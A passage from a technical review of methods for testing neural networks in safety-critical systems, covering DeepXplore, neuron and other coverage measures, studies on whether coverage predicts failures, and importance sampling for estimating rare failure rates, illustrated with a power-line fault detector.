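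Foretellix is most concerned about situations that no developer thought of. If no network was trained on driving on the left, or on people painted on the side of a bus, all of them may fail in those situations, and neuron coverage can still reach 100%. Foretellix also doubts that a carmaker could get its competitors' networks for comparison. The tool's developers agreed that full coverage does not guarantee that every possible bug has been found, and that shared errors are a limitation of differential testing. They acknowledged that some inputs fool several networks at once, but replied that many errors do not carry over from one network to another, and that DeepXplore looks for those.

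When only one of the three networks is correct, DeepXplore does produce a test, but the majority label is wrong. A company that retrains on that label teaches the correct network to miss the fault. A person who reviews the disagreement could catch the error, but the vote is meant to avoid that labour, so the company may be tempted to skip the review.

Majority labels did work on handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 60,000 in the training set and retrained three networks. Accuracy was 1% to 3% higher than after adding the same number of random or adversarial images. For a lead of 3 percentage points, the competing network must have scored 97% or less, below the 98.3% to 99.0% listed for the original digit networks, so the comparison may have been weak. Digits are also a favourable case for voting, because each network is nearly always right.

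### Realism and its price

For photographs and driving scenes, DeepXplore has three constraints. One allows only changes in brightness, another alters a single small rectangle to imitate something blocking the lens, and the third adds many tiny dark squares to imitate dirt. These constraints are not enough to keep the images realistic if the search starts from an unrealistic one. The developers told Foretellix that when they started from random noise, the search found disagreements on inputs that did not look like real images.

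Even with real seeds, DeepXplore can generate mostly invalid images. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, ran it on four digit networks and identified invalid images with a second model that estimates how typical an image is of the training data. The single rectangle produced over 90% invalid images, and the tiny squares less than 1%. With the brightness constraint, 94% of the images were invalid for one network, 63% for another and below 1% for the remaining two. Invalid images also inflated neuron coverage. For the smallest network, valid tests covered 38.5% of the neurons, and all tests together covered 55.8%.

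Dola and colleagues then added a term to the joint objective that rewards typical images:

new objective = old objective + λ × estimated likelihood of the input

This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the digit networks and 1.6 times as many for networks that read house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

However, "valid" here means that a model judges the input to be similar to the training data. The researchers chose the model's cut-off to separate digits from pictures of clothing. A partly covered digit may fail this check even if people can read it. The added term also steers the search away from real but rare inputs.

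In a 2019 version of their paper, Pei and colleagues name further limits. Their constraints cover only a small part of what can happen to a real image, and simulating realistic shadows from other objects was still an open problem. The search depends on a gradient that is difficult to compute for rain or snow. A local search from seed inputs also cannot show that no errors remain. Clark Barrett, who helped develop a tool that proves properties of small networks, praised DeepXplore's search methods to R&D World but made the same point about testing in general.

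### What a search on the power line would involve

The grid company would first need a second network, which it could train itself. Before any search, it should run both networks on its existing recordings, because a recorded fault on which they disagree is certainly realistic and takes almost no work to find.

The brightness rule has no obvious counterpart for currents and voltages, so the search would adjust the simulator's settings instead of the measurements themselves. Most simulators do not supply gradients, but the company could estimate them by running the simulation again with one setting slightly changed. For a fault of 100 ohms, for example,

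slope for resistance ≈ (objective at 101 ohms − objective at 100 ohms) / 1 ohm

With four settings, each step would take five simulations, which is a manageable number. The method works for settings that vary smoothly, but not for a choice between types of fault, so the company would have to run a separate search for each type.

Suppose the company trains network A on faults of up to 10 ohms and network B on faults of up to 500 ohms. Starting from a 5-ohm fault that both detect, the search could raise the resistance until only B trips. This would expose the gap in A's training data. The simulator would confirm that the fault is real, so no vote between the networks is needed. If both training sets end at 10 ohms, the two networks may start to miss faults at about the same resistance, and the search would then find little disagreement. The company could still find the missed faults by checking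 the networks' outputs against the simulator's labels, but the second network would then only help to steer the search.

### What became of the tool

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the 2019 version, predicted that DeepXplore would be a paper that everyone else claims to have beaten, and that is roughly what happened. In *Test4Deep*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2019) removed the need for a second network by comparing a network's output on the altered input with its output on the original. They report 4.59% more test cases than DeepXplore on average, and higher neuron coverage. Using one network avoids the problem of errors shared between networks, but the comparison is a metamorphic relation, so it misses errors that are the same on both inputs.

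Researchers still test networks by comparing them. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) count a disagreement between two networks as a failure in one of their two test settings. In the other, which uses a single network, they are more cautious and treat a changed answer as a sign of instability rather than a definite error. Their tool needs no access to the weights, and it alters a compressed description of the image instead of the pixels, which tends to keep the result closer to the original. They compare it with three newer tools but not with DeepXplore.

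DeepXplore has become hard to use. Its instructions call for Python 2.7, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2020, and for a 2017 version of the machine learning library TensorFlow. The guide to testing one's own networks still reads "Coming soon". The algorithm is short, so a company would probably find it easier to write its own version of the search.

Pei and colleagues' project page lists later versions of the paper and a good deal of press coverage, but no use by an infrastructure operator. There appears to be no published account of anyone applying DeepXplore to a power grid, a waterworks, a railway or a nuclear plant.

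## Coverage measures and how much testing is enough

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to steer its search towards new inputs and to determine when the search can stop. The second use matters more to the grid company. If the company reports 5,000 tests without a missed fault, a reviewer will ask whether those tests were thorough. Activating every neuron is weak evidence of thoroughness, because DeepXplore could reach 100% neuron coverage with a few dozen inputs. Researchers soon proposed stricter measures of test adequacy, which is how thorough a set of tests is by a stated standard.

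Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, name three properties that a coverage measure needs. The score must never fall when someone adds tests, so if every test in set X is also in set Y, then

coverage(X) ≤ coverage(Y)

The score must also not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much testing remains. Neuron coverage has all three properties, since a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it.

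A measure can have these properties and still be useless. Take the number of tests run so far, divided by 1,000 and capped at 100%. It never falls, it doesn't depend on the order, and it has a maximum, but running the same test 1,000 times gives a perfect score. A coverage measure therefore also has to track something that matters. For a safety argument that means failures: of two test sets of the same size, the one with higher coverage should usually reveal more of them. (The sizes have to match because a larger set tends to have higher coverage and to find more failures anyway.)

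### Sections and boundaries of a neuron's range

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either on or off. Several later measures also use how strongly it is activated, and Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) define the main ones in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. For k-multisection coverage, the tester runs the training data through the network, records each neuron's lowest and highest activation, and divides the range between them into k equal sections. Then

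k-multisection coverage = number of sections that at least one test reaches / (number of neurons × k)

Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 on the training data, and this range is divided into five equal sections (k = 5). Tests that produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach only the first and fourth sections, so this neuron's coverage is 40%.

Neuron boundary coverage measures how many of the regions outside the neurons' training ranges are reached by tests. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training activation and one below its lowest. The lower region may be impossible to reach, because a ReLU neuron's activation never goes below zero, and zero is often already its lowest value in training. The highest achievable score can therefore be far below 100%, and the tester may not know how far.

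The choice of measure affects the score enormously. Usman and colleagues applied several of them to the ordinary test sets of a photograph classifier called ResNet20 and of TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates from runway images how far an aircraft is from the centre line:

| Measure | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 14.0% | 52.9% |
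| Sections, k = 10 | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Sections, k = 1,000 | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundaries | 5.6% | 2.0% |

Coverage for the same photographs ranges from 5.6% to 100%. Low scores are also hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0, almost a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons were never active. Usman and colleagues suspect that its simulated test images lack variety, but some of those neurons may stay inactive for every possible runway, in which case no new test would activate them.

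### Surprise relative to the training data

Surprise coverage rests on the idea that a good test set should include inputs unlike those the network was trained on. The tester records the activations of a chosen layer for every training input. In a simplified form, the surprise of a test input is

surprise = distance from its activations to the nearest activations of any training input

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the training inputs produced the activations (1, 2) and (4, 6). A test input that produces (1, 5) is 3 away from the first and about 3.2 away from the second, so its surprise is 3. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester picks an upper limit and divides the range into buckets. With five buckets between 0 and 10, tests with surprises of 0.5, 1.2 and 3 reach two buckets, so coverage is 40%.

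Rare inputs should get high surprise scores, which makes the measure attractive for finding rare failures, but the most worrying inputs on the company's line may get low ones. A tree that touches a conductor through a high resistance can change the current by only 1%. The network's activations may then be almost the same as for a healthy line, which would cause both the missed fault and its low surprise score. Random noise can get a high score even though no grid would produce it.

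### Combinations of input features

Some coverage measures don't use the tested network at all. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that measures tied to a network's structure can be a burden when developers keep retraining it. They argue for using both kinds of measure together.

One independent measure is input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed in 2023. A separate network learns to compress each input into a few numerical features. The tester divides each feature's range into levels and counts how many combinations of levels the tests include. The tester usually combines only two or three features at a time, because the number of all possible combinations grows too fast.

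Suppose there are three features, fault resistance, fault distance and load, and each is either low (L) or high (H). Each of the three pairs of features has four combinations, making 12 in total. The four tests LLL, LHH, HLH and HHL cover all 12, so pairwise coverage is 100%. But they cover only four of the eight combinations of all three features, and HHH is among those missing. If the neural network fails only for a high-resistance fault at the far end of the line under heavy load, these tests will not reveal it. Testing all combinations of every three features would, but it could still miss a failure that depends on four.

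### Layer-wise Neural Coverage

All of these measures depend on settings that somebody has to choose, such as a threshold or a number of sections. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has none. It measures how widely the activations in each layer spread over the test set. For one neuron, the spread is the variance:

variance = average of (activation − average activation)²

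Neurons in a layer also rise and fall together, and the covariance of two neurons measures how strongly. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the covariances of all pairs in a layer, ignoring minus signs:

layer score = sum of absolute covariances / (number of neurons in the layer)²

The total is the sum over all layers.

The argument for NLC starts with the fact that thresholds discard information about neuron activations. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 9 count as the same, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as different. Yuan and colleagues set eight requirements for a coverage measure, including that it should use the exact activations, account for how neurons work together, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and need no settings. NLC was the only measure to meet all eight, and it did better than the others in their experiments.

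Kim and colleagues found that NLC lacks all three basic properties. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, even though the larger set includes both original tests and the added ones may be important borderline cases.

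Yuan and colleagues had seen this problem and proposed counting a test only if it raises the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests do not count. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and the next two tests raise it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the ordinary test sets of three networks 20 times. For small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. For the larger and more varied ImageNet photographs, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%.

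The score also has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset, so the score mostly described that layer, although it was meant to describe all of them. Adding up covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two three-neuron examples in which different neurons vary together but the covariances add up to 16 in both. They suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill and is 56 in one example and 48 in the other, although they admit that this would not solve the other problems.

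Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that certain test sets should score higher than others, then checked which measures ranked them that way. For example, they expected an ordinary test set to score higher than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classified as before, and only NLC produced that ranking. Kim and colleagues tested the assumption with 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with a deliberately planted fault. The ordinary tests exposed 44 mutants and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the expected ranking cannot be taken for granted.

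The critics are not entirely neutral, since Jinhan Kim helped to develop surprise coverage, a rival measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the example with four activations. Kim and colleagues also accept that the other half of the original evidence, in which NLC guided a search for new inputs, came from a properly designed experiment. A search only has to compare each input's score with the last, so the missing maximum does no harm there. Yuan and colleagues had advised developers simply to make the score as high as possible. NLC may therefore help the grid company find new tests, but the company cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

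### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Three studies examined how coverage relates to failures or to robustness, and they varied different things. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* kept the tests the same and varied the networks. It used 25 networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, and 75 copies retrained with adversarial images. Robustness here means how large a change to an image has to be before the network's answer changes. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every possible pair of networks and calculates

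share of pairs ranked the same way on both scales − share ranked the opposite way

Neuron coverage was negatively correlated with one estimate of robustness, with coefficients from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage was not significantly correlated with a second estimate.

That surprising result shows which network scores higher on the same tests, so it doesn't quite answer a tester's question. The company has one network and wants to know which tests to run on it. The retraining experiment comes closer to answering this, and it found that coverage and robustness did not rise together for any of the coverage measures. If coverage were a good guide, adversarial images that raised it more should also have made the retrained network more robust.

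In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied the tests by adding a term that rewards higher neuron coverage, with an adjustable weight, to two standard methods for making adversarial images. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six classifiers and two driving networks. They measured coverage at four thresholds, which gave 64 combinations of method, network and threshold. In only two combinations, higher coverage correlated strongly with a larger share of images that fooled the network, and in 33 the correlation was negative. Both strong correlations came from one digit classifier under one attack method. With the other method, the same classifier's correlations at those thresholds were slightly negative.

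Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, in 44 of the 64 combinations, and it often pushed the network's answers towards a few classes, so the tests produced a narrower range of outputs.

The design of the experiment may explain some of this, because a search with two aims usually does worse on each. When the weight on coverage rose from zero to its highest value, the share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35% on average, and some of that fall would probably have occurred with any second aim. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements when its coverage term was switched on. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, and their results support that well, but they do not call the measure useless.

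The most relevant comparison for ordinary failures is *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021). They used only natural images, without adversarial changes. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, because many wrong answers have the same cause. Then they checked whether test sets with higher scores contained more faults.

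Besides seven coverage measures, they tested two measures of diversity, which need only the images. The better one, geometric diversity, describes each image by a list of features from a separate network and calculates the squared volume that these lists span:

geometric diversity = determinant of (V × transpose of V)

where each row of V holds one image's features. With two images and two features, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are nearly the same, give 0.01.

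| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage (neurons among the k most active in their layer) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage (upper boundary only) | 2 |
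| Surprise coverage, based on distance | 0 |

Across the seven coverage measures, 18 of 210 settings showed a statistically significant relation between coverage and faults. About five would have done so by chance if there were no relation, so coverage and faults are almost unrelated.

Geometric diversity correlated consistently but not strongly with the number of faults. For the two networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.39, so diversity accounts for about 7% to 15% of the variation in rank. Part of the correlation could also come from the method, since the clusters and the diversity score both depend on image features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this on two networks by counting how many clusters of ordinary images were represented in each test set, and found no significant positive link between that count and the number of faults.

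A diversity score can't be used to decide when to stop testing either, because it can fall as tests are added. Adding an image that nearly copies an earlier one can shrink the volume towards zero. The score works for comparing sets of equal size, as in this study. A grid company would also need a good way to extract features from currents and voltages, whereas networks that extract features from photographs are freely available.

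### Studies that found a positive relation

Other studies have been more favourable. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues found early signs that higher neuron coverage goes with more detected errors. DeepGauge is a set of measures, and its developers found that adding adversarial images raised most of the scores. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identified the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions and then measured how varied the tests are for those neurons. They report that this was useful on several systems. Neuron path coverage has a similar aim and looks at the routes by which a network reaches its decisions, which Kim and colleagues compare to following the control flow of an ordinary program. They also describe input distribution coverage as strongly correlated with fault detection.

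Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the test inputs. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, earlier studies found a positive correlation when the tests included adversarial images and no significant one when the images were natural. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into small regions, and adversarial images turn up in nearly all of them, while natural images occupy few. A search designed to fool the network will therefore raise coverage as it finds failures, even though the higher coverage is not what leads it to them.

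This explanation fits neuron coverage and its close relatives well. It is less informative about measures based on important neurons or input features, which have had fewer independent tests. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to include importance-driven coverage in their comparison but could not get its software to run on their networks. Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem in 2025. All three critical studies used images, so coverage may behave differently for power-grid signals, though there is no particular reason to expect it to do better.

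### Two tools from 2026

Software that does not run has often hindered work in this field, and Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) built *ADEPT* to solve this problem. The tool calculates neuron coverage and its variants, surprise, input distribution coverage and several other scores with one kind of command, and it stores intermediate results to speed up repeated runs. It accepts networks built with Keras, a widely used programming library. Kao and colleagues do not examine which scores predict failures, but their tool would make that comparison much easier to run, including on power-grid data.

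ADEPT also calculates a mutation score:

mutation score = mutants that the tests distinguish from the original / all mutants

Mutants can be made by altering a trained network's weights or by planting a mistake before training. The second kind seems particularly useful for the grid company, which could train a copy of its network on data without any faults above 100 ohms and run its tests on both networks. If the two give the same decisions on every test, the tests probably contain too few high-resistance faults, or both networks miss them. A coverage figure of 83% would not identify either problem. The method only checks for mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

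*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) addresses combinations of disturbances. Suppose a tester can change the contrast, scale and blur of an image, each at six levels including "none". That makes 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs only the tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the rest.

If the changes act independently, the predicted accuracy under all of them is the product of the accuracies under each one. A network that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images under all three. But the changes often interact, so the tool trains a second model on the results for one and two changes to estimate the results for larger combinations. On four image tasks and one language task, the tool's overall error was below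 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network.

Finding a network's weaknesses this way takes little effort. The company could vary sensor noise, fault resistance and load, and then test most heavily where the predictions are worst. But a prediction error of even one percentage point would be ten times the failure rate that the company can accept. The method is also least reliable for the failures that matter most here. If a network handles every pair of disturbances correctly and fails only when three coincide, tests with one or two changes won't reveal the problem, and the method will wrongly predict that the network can handle all three together.

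### What full neuron coverage would leave untested on the line

Suppose the company's network, like the small fault detector described at the beginning, has layers of 256 and 128 neurons and a single output neuron. Full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 means that each of these 385 neurons has been active in at least one test. The 384 neurons before the output have more than 10^115 conceivable on/off patterns (though many can never occur), but a handful of patterns may be enough to activate every neuron once.

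| Left untested | Why coverage can still be 100% |
|---|---|
| Faults of any kind | Windows from a healthy line activate neurons too |
| Faults that draw little current | Ordinary short circuits may already have activated the same neurons |
| Rare combinations, such as high resistance at the far end under heavy load | Each neuron has to be active only once, in any test |
| Whether the decisions are right | A missed fault counts as much as a detected one |
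| Whether the trip comes in time | Coverage is calculated from single windows, not from the course of a fault |
| Broken sensors, switching operations and whatever else the simulator lacks | The other tests can activate all the neurons |
| The breaker, the wiring and the software around the network | They contain no neurons |

The second row is the most serious. A neuron might respond when one of the three currents differs from the other two. A short circuit that raises one current tenfold would activate it strongly, while the tree that draws 6 amperes would activate it only slightly, and whether the network trips would depend on that slight activation. Since the short circuit already covers the neuron, a search guided by neuron coverage would not be directed toward the tree.

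Dividing the neuron's range into 1,000 sections would help somewhat, because weak and strong activations would then count separately. But healthy loads are never perfectly balanced, so they may reach the same section as the tree, in which case the score would be the same whether or not the tests included the tree.

### Coverage of hazards instead of neurons

An alternative is to count the situations that the tests should include. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for machines such as driverless cars and drones. They consider neuron coverage weak evidence about the safety of a whole system and want to define adequate testing by the system's specifications and hazards.

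They describe three levels of coverage. Tests should include the relevant objects, events and changes of state. Tests should also include known failure modes and the combinations of conditions that lead to harm. Finally, tests should concentrate on the limits of the safety argument, such as the edge of the conditions for which the designers have promised correct behaviour, or the point at which a backup takes over. When a test fails, the testers should record the conditions and group similar failures, and later tests must cover each group.

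The agenda contains no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether this kind of coverage predicts failures better than the others. It is more directly connected to failures, because each item is on the list for a safety reason. If the list is fixed, it also has the three basic properties: new tests never lower the score, their order doesn't matter, and the maximum is 100%.

For the power line, the company could list five kinds of fault, six resistance ranges, four line sections and three load levels, which makes 360 combinations. One simulated fault for each would give full coverage, including the low-current faults that neuron coverage can leave out. But detecting one fault is little evidence that the network will detect others in the same combination. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses at most one fault in 1,000 within every combination would take 360 × 2,995, or about 1.1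 million, simulated faults. The company could simulate fewer faults for combinations that rarely occur, if it knew how common each one is.

The engineers who write the list may also forget a kind of fault, such as a broken conductor on dry ground, and the tests can then reach 100% coverage without including it. If such a fault later occurs in service, the engineers should add it to the list, which will lower the coverage of the existing tests below 100%. Unlike the drop in NLC, this drop clearly means that the company knows of a kind of fault it has not yet tested.

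## Estimating failure rates and proving properties

Full coverage of the company's list would show that the tests include every listed kind of fault, but not how often the network will miss a real one. Tests and calculations can support three quite different statements about the network:

- It misses a particular simulated fault of 300 ohms at the far end of the line.
- It misses about 8 in 10,000 real faults.
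- It trips for every fault below 10 ohms.

One failed test is enough to show that a system fails on a particular fault. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each kind of fault occurs in service. A claim about every fault below 10 ohms needs a proof, because that range contains infinitely many resistances and no one can test them all. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also distinguishes finding individual failures from estimating their probability, and describes the estimate as the more comprehensive assessment.

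### Searching for the likeliest failure

DeepXplore changes an input until the networks disagree, however improbable the resulting input is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes it for systems that run over many time steps in a simulator, with random disturbances such as sensor noise. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the task is to

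maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

where s stands for the state at each step, a for the disturbance, and P for the probability of the whole sequence. The search program must be able to restart the simulator and advance it by a step. After each step it needs to know how probable that step was and whether a failure has occurred. It does not need access to the network's weights.

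Suppose one failure requires two disturbances with a probability of 0.01 each, and another requires five with a probability of 0.2 each. The first sequence has a probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.00032, so the search should return the second, even though no single disturbance in it is unusual. The method has been used to find the most likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Another version looks for failures of one system that another system avoids, which helps when comparing a new release with the old one.

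The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure rate. For example, if the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in 100 million and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in a billion, the others add up to one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the probability of the most likely one.

### Sampling rare cases more often

The plain way to estimate a failure rate is to draw simulated faults in the proportions in which they occur and count the misses. Almost all the runs then go to common faults. Importance sampling draws the rare ones more often and corrects for this with a weight:

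weight = probability of the input in operation / probability of the input under the altered sampling

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed runs / number of runs

Suppose one real fault in 100 is a broken conductor, and the company makes broken conductors half of its 1,000 simulated faults. Each simulated broken conductor has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other fault has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the network misses 40 of the 500 broken conductors and none of the other faults, 4% of the runs fail. The estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0008, just within the target of one in 1,000.

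This result is fragile, because a single miss among the 500 ordinary faults would have added 1.98/1,000, or about 0.002, which is twice the target. A sample of 500 is too small to rule out such misses. The altered sampling gives better information about broken conductors but worse information about all other faults.

The savings can still be enormous. Suppose failures have a probability of one in a million in operation and 0.1 under the altered sampling. If they all have the same weight, it is 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. In 1,000 runs the tester expects about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The number of failures typically varies by about 10 from one batch of 1,000 runs to the next, so the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling also needs about 100 failures for that precision, and it would take 100 million runs to collect them. (In practice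 the weights differ from one failure to another, which makes the error larger.)

### A failure region that the sampling never visits

The formula is correct only if the altered sampling can produce every input that causes a failure in operation. Suppose the system in the last example has a second group of failures, with a total probability of one in 100,000, caused by inputs that the altered sampling never produces. The true failure rate is then 0.000011, but the 1,000 runs still give an estimate of 0.000001 with a calculated relative error of about 10%. The estimate is one-eleventh of the true rate, and testers cannot detect this from the runs alone.

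Common estimation methods can miss a failure region and underestimate the failure rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on a mathematical example with two failure regions and a known answer. One method repeatedly moves its sampling towards the failures it has already found. In its simplest form, it settled on one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Another method, which repeatedly continues from the runs closest to failure, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The first method performed well when it sampled around two centres instead of one, but a tester rarely knows how many centres are enough. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also notes that efficient estimates often require a sampling distribution with several separate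 peaks.

Arief and colleagues' method calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. It assumes that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails, so a network that passes a test would also pass under all milder conditions. For example, if the network detects a fault of 200 ohms at 80% of the maximum load, the tester may assume that it detects every fault with a lower resistance and a lower load. The method counts all conditions that the tests have not shown to be safe as failures, so apart from sampling error it can overestimate the failure rate but not underestimate it. In a simulation of one car following another, the method took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

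The assumption is physically plausible for the power line but doubtful for a neural network, which might miss a fault at 300 ohms and detect one at 400. Plain random runs are a simple check that does not depend on this assumption. If the true rate in the example were one in a million, 300,000 such runs would most likely contain no failures, but with the second region included they would contain about three.

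### Learning from weaker versions

To choose a good altered sampling distribution, testers need some idea of where the failures are, but a good network fails too rarely for testers to learn this from its own runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) got around this by using the failures of earlier versions of the network. They tested two learned systems in simulation, a driver that must not hit a wall and a controller that must keep a humanoid figure on its feet. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid controller fell only once in 110,000 runs. It fell much more often during training, and the researchers used the training records to train a second network that predicts the probability of failure from each starting condition.

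To choose a test, the program draws a starting condition from the operational distribution and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. It keeps a condition with a 4% chance of failure 20% of the time, and one with a 1% chance 10% of the time. If the predictions are right, using the square root gives the smallest possible error. Each condition's weight is the average probability of keeping a condition divided by the probability of keeping that one.

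| | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| Typical saving in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

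With the numbers of runs in the last two rows, the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guided testing needed 14 and 34 times fewer runs for these estimates, a much smaller reduction than in the search for a single failure. The reduction is smaller because an estimate has to account for all the conditions that can cause failures, while a search can concentrate on the most promising ones and stop at the first failure.

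A simpler search, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often worked well for the humanoid. But it found no failures for one controller, because that controller had learned to handle those conditions while still failing on others.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final version's failures have nothing in common with earlier ones. They suggest running plain tests alongside the guided ones and using the plain result if it includes several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. These experiments are from 2018 and used simulated games and robots, so the reduction in testing may be quite different elsewhere. The 2024 work on failure probabilities extended guided sampling by letting it depend on the state the system has reached.

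The grid company could save copies of its neural network during training and record which simulated faults each copy misses. The records would probably help testers find high-resistance faults that the final network misses, because weaker copies are likely to miss those too. But late in training, the network might learn to ignore small changes in current because they caused false trips. It would then miss faults that the earlier copies detected, and testers who relied on the earlier copies' records would be less likely to test for those faults.

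### How common each condition is

Every weight depends on how often an input occurs in operation, so somebody has to estimate those frequencies. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while reversing those numbers gives 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and a test set in that ratio would give 90.7%.

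His 2026 proposal, which uses automatic trains as its example, attaches probabilities to a structured description of the operating conditions. Engineers divide each condition, such as track curvature or wind speed, into classes and estimate how often each class occurs. They describe the dependencies between conditions with simple functions, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Filling in a complete table of these probabilities by hand would be impractical, since ten conditions with five classes each already have almost 10 million combinations.

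Dependencies between conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. Suppose the ground under the company's line is dry 20% of the time and the load is heavy 20% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4% of the time. But hot weather dries the ground and increases the demand for air conditioning. If the load is heavy during half of the dry periods, they coincide 10% of the time, and a model that ignores the connection understates the frequency of this combination by a factor of 2.5.

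Testers can draw new tests from such a model or reweight old results to match it. Each result's weight is the modelled frequency of its class divided by that class's share of the tests, as in importance sampling. Reweighting cannot correct for a class that has no tests.

The company can also use the model to calculate how many tests it needs. Suppose its network fails half as often as the target allows, and the company accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a network this good and a 5% risk of passing one exactly at the limit. It then needs about 31,500 random tests according to Wiesbrock's formula. The zero-failure test needs only 2,995, but this network would have a 22% chance of passing it.

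Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the conditions until all tests in a class are equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable, but cites earlier experiments to argue that a rough model is better than none. This is convincing for a system that has to be right 90% of the time, but with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, a single overlooked class can cause as many failures as the target allows.

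Real data on rare classes also accumulate slowly. If the company pools the records of 300 similar lines, it can expect about 30 broken conductors a year. That is enough to estimate their frequency to within about 18%, provided someone notices these faults.

### What simulator error does to an estimate

A simulation can only estimate how often the network fails in the simulator:

total error = sampling error + (failure rate in the simulator − failure rate in reality)

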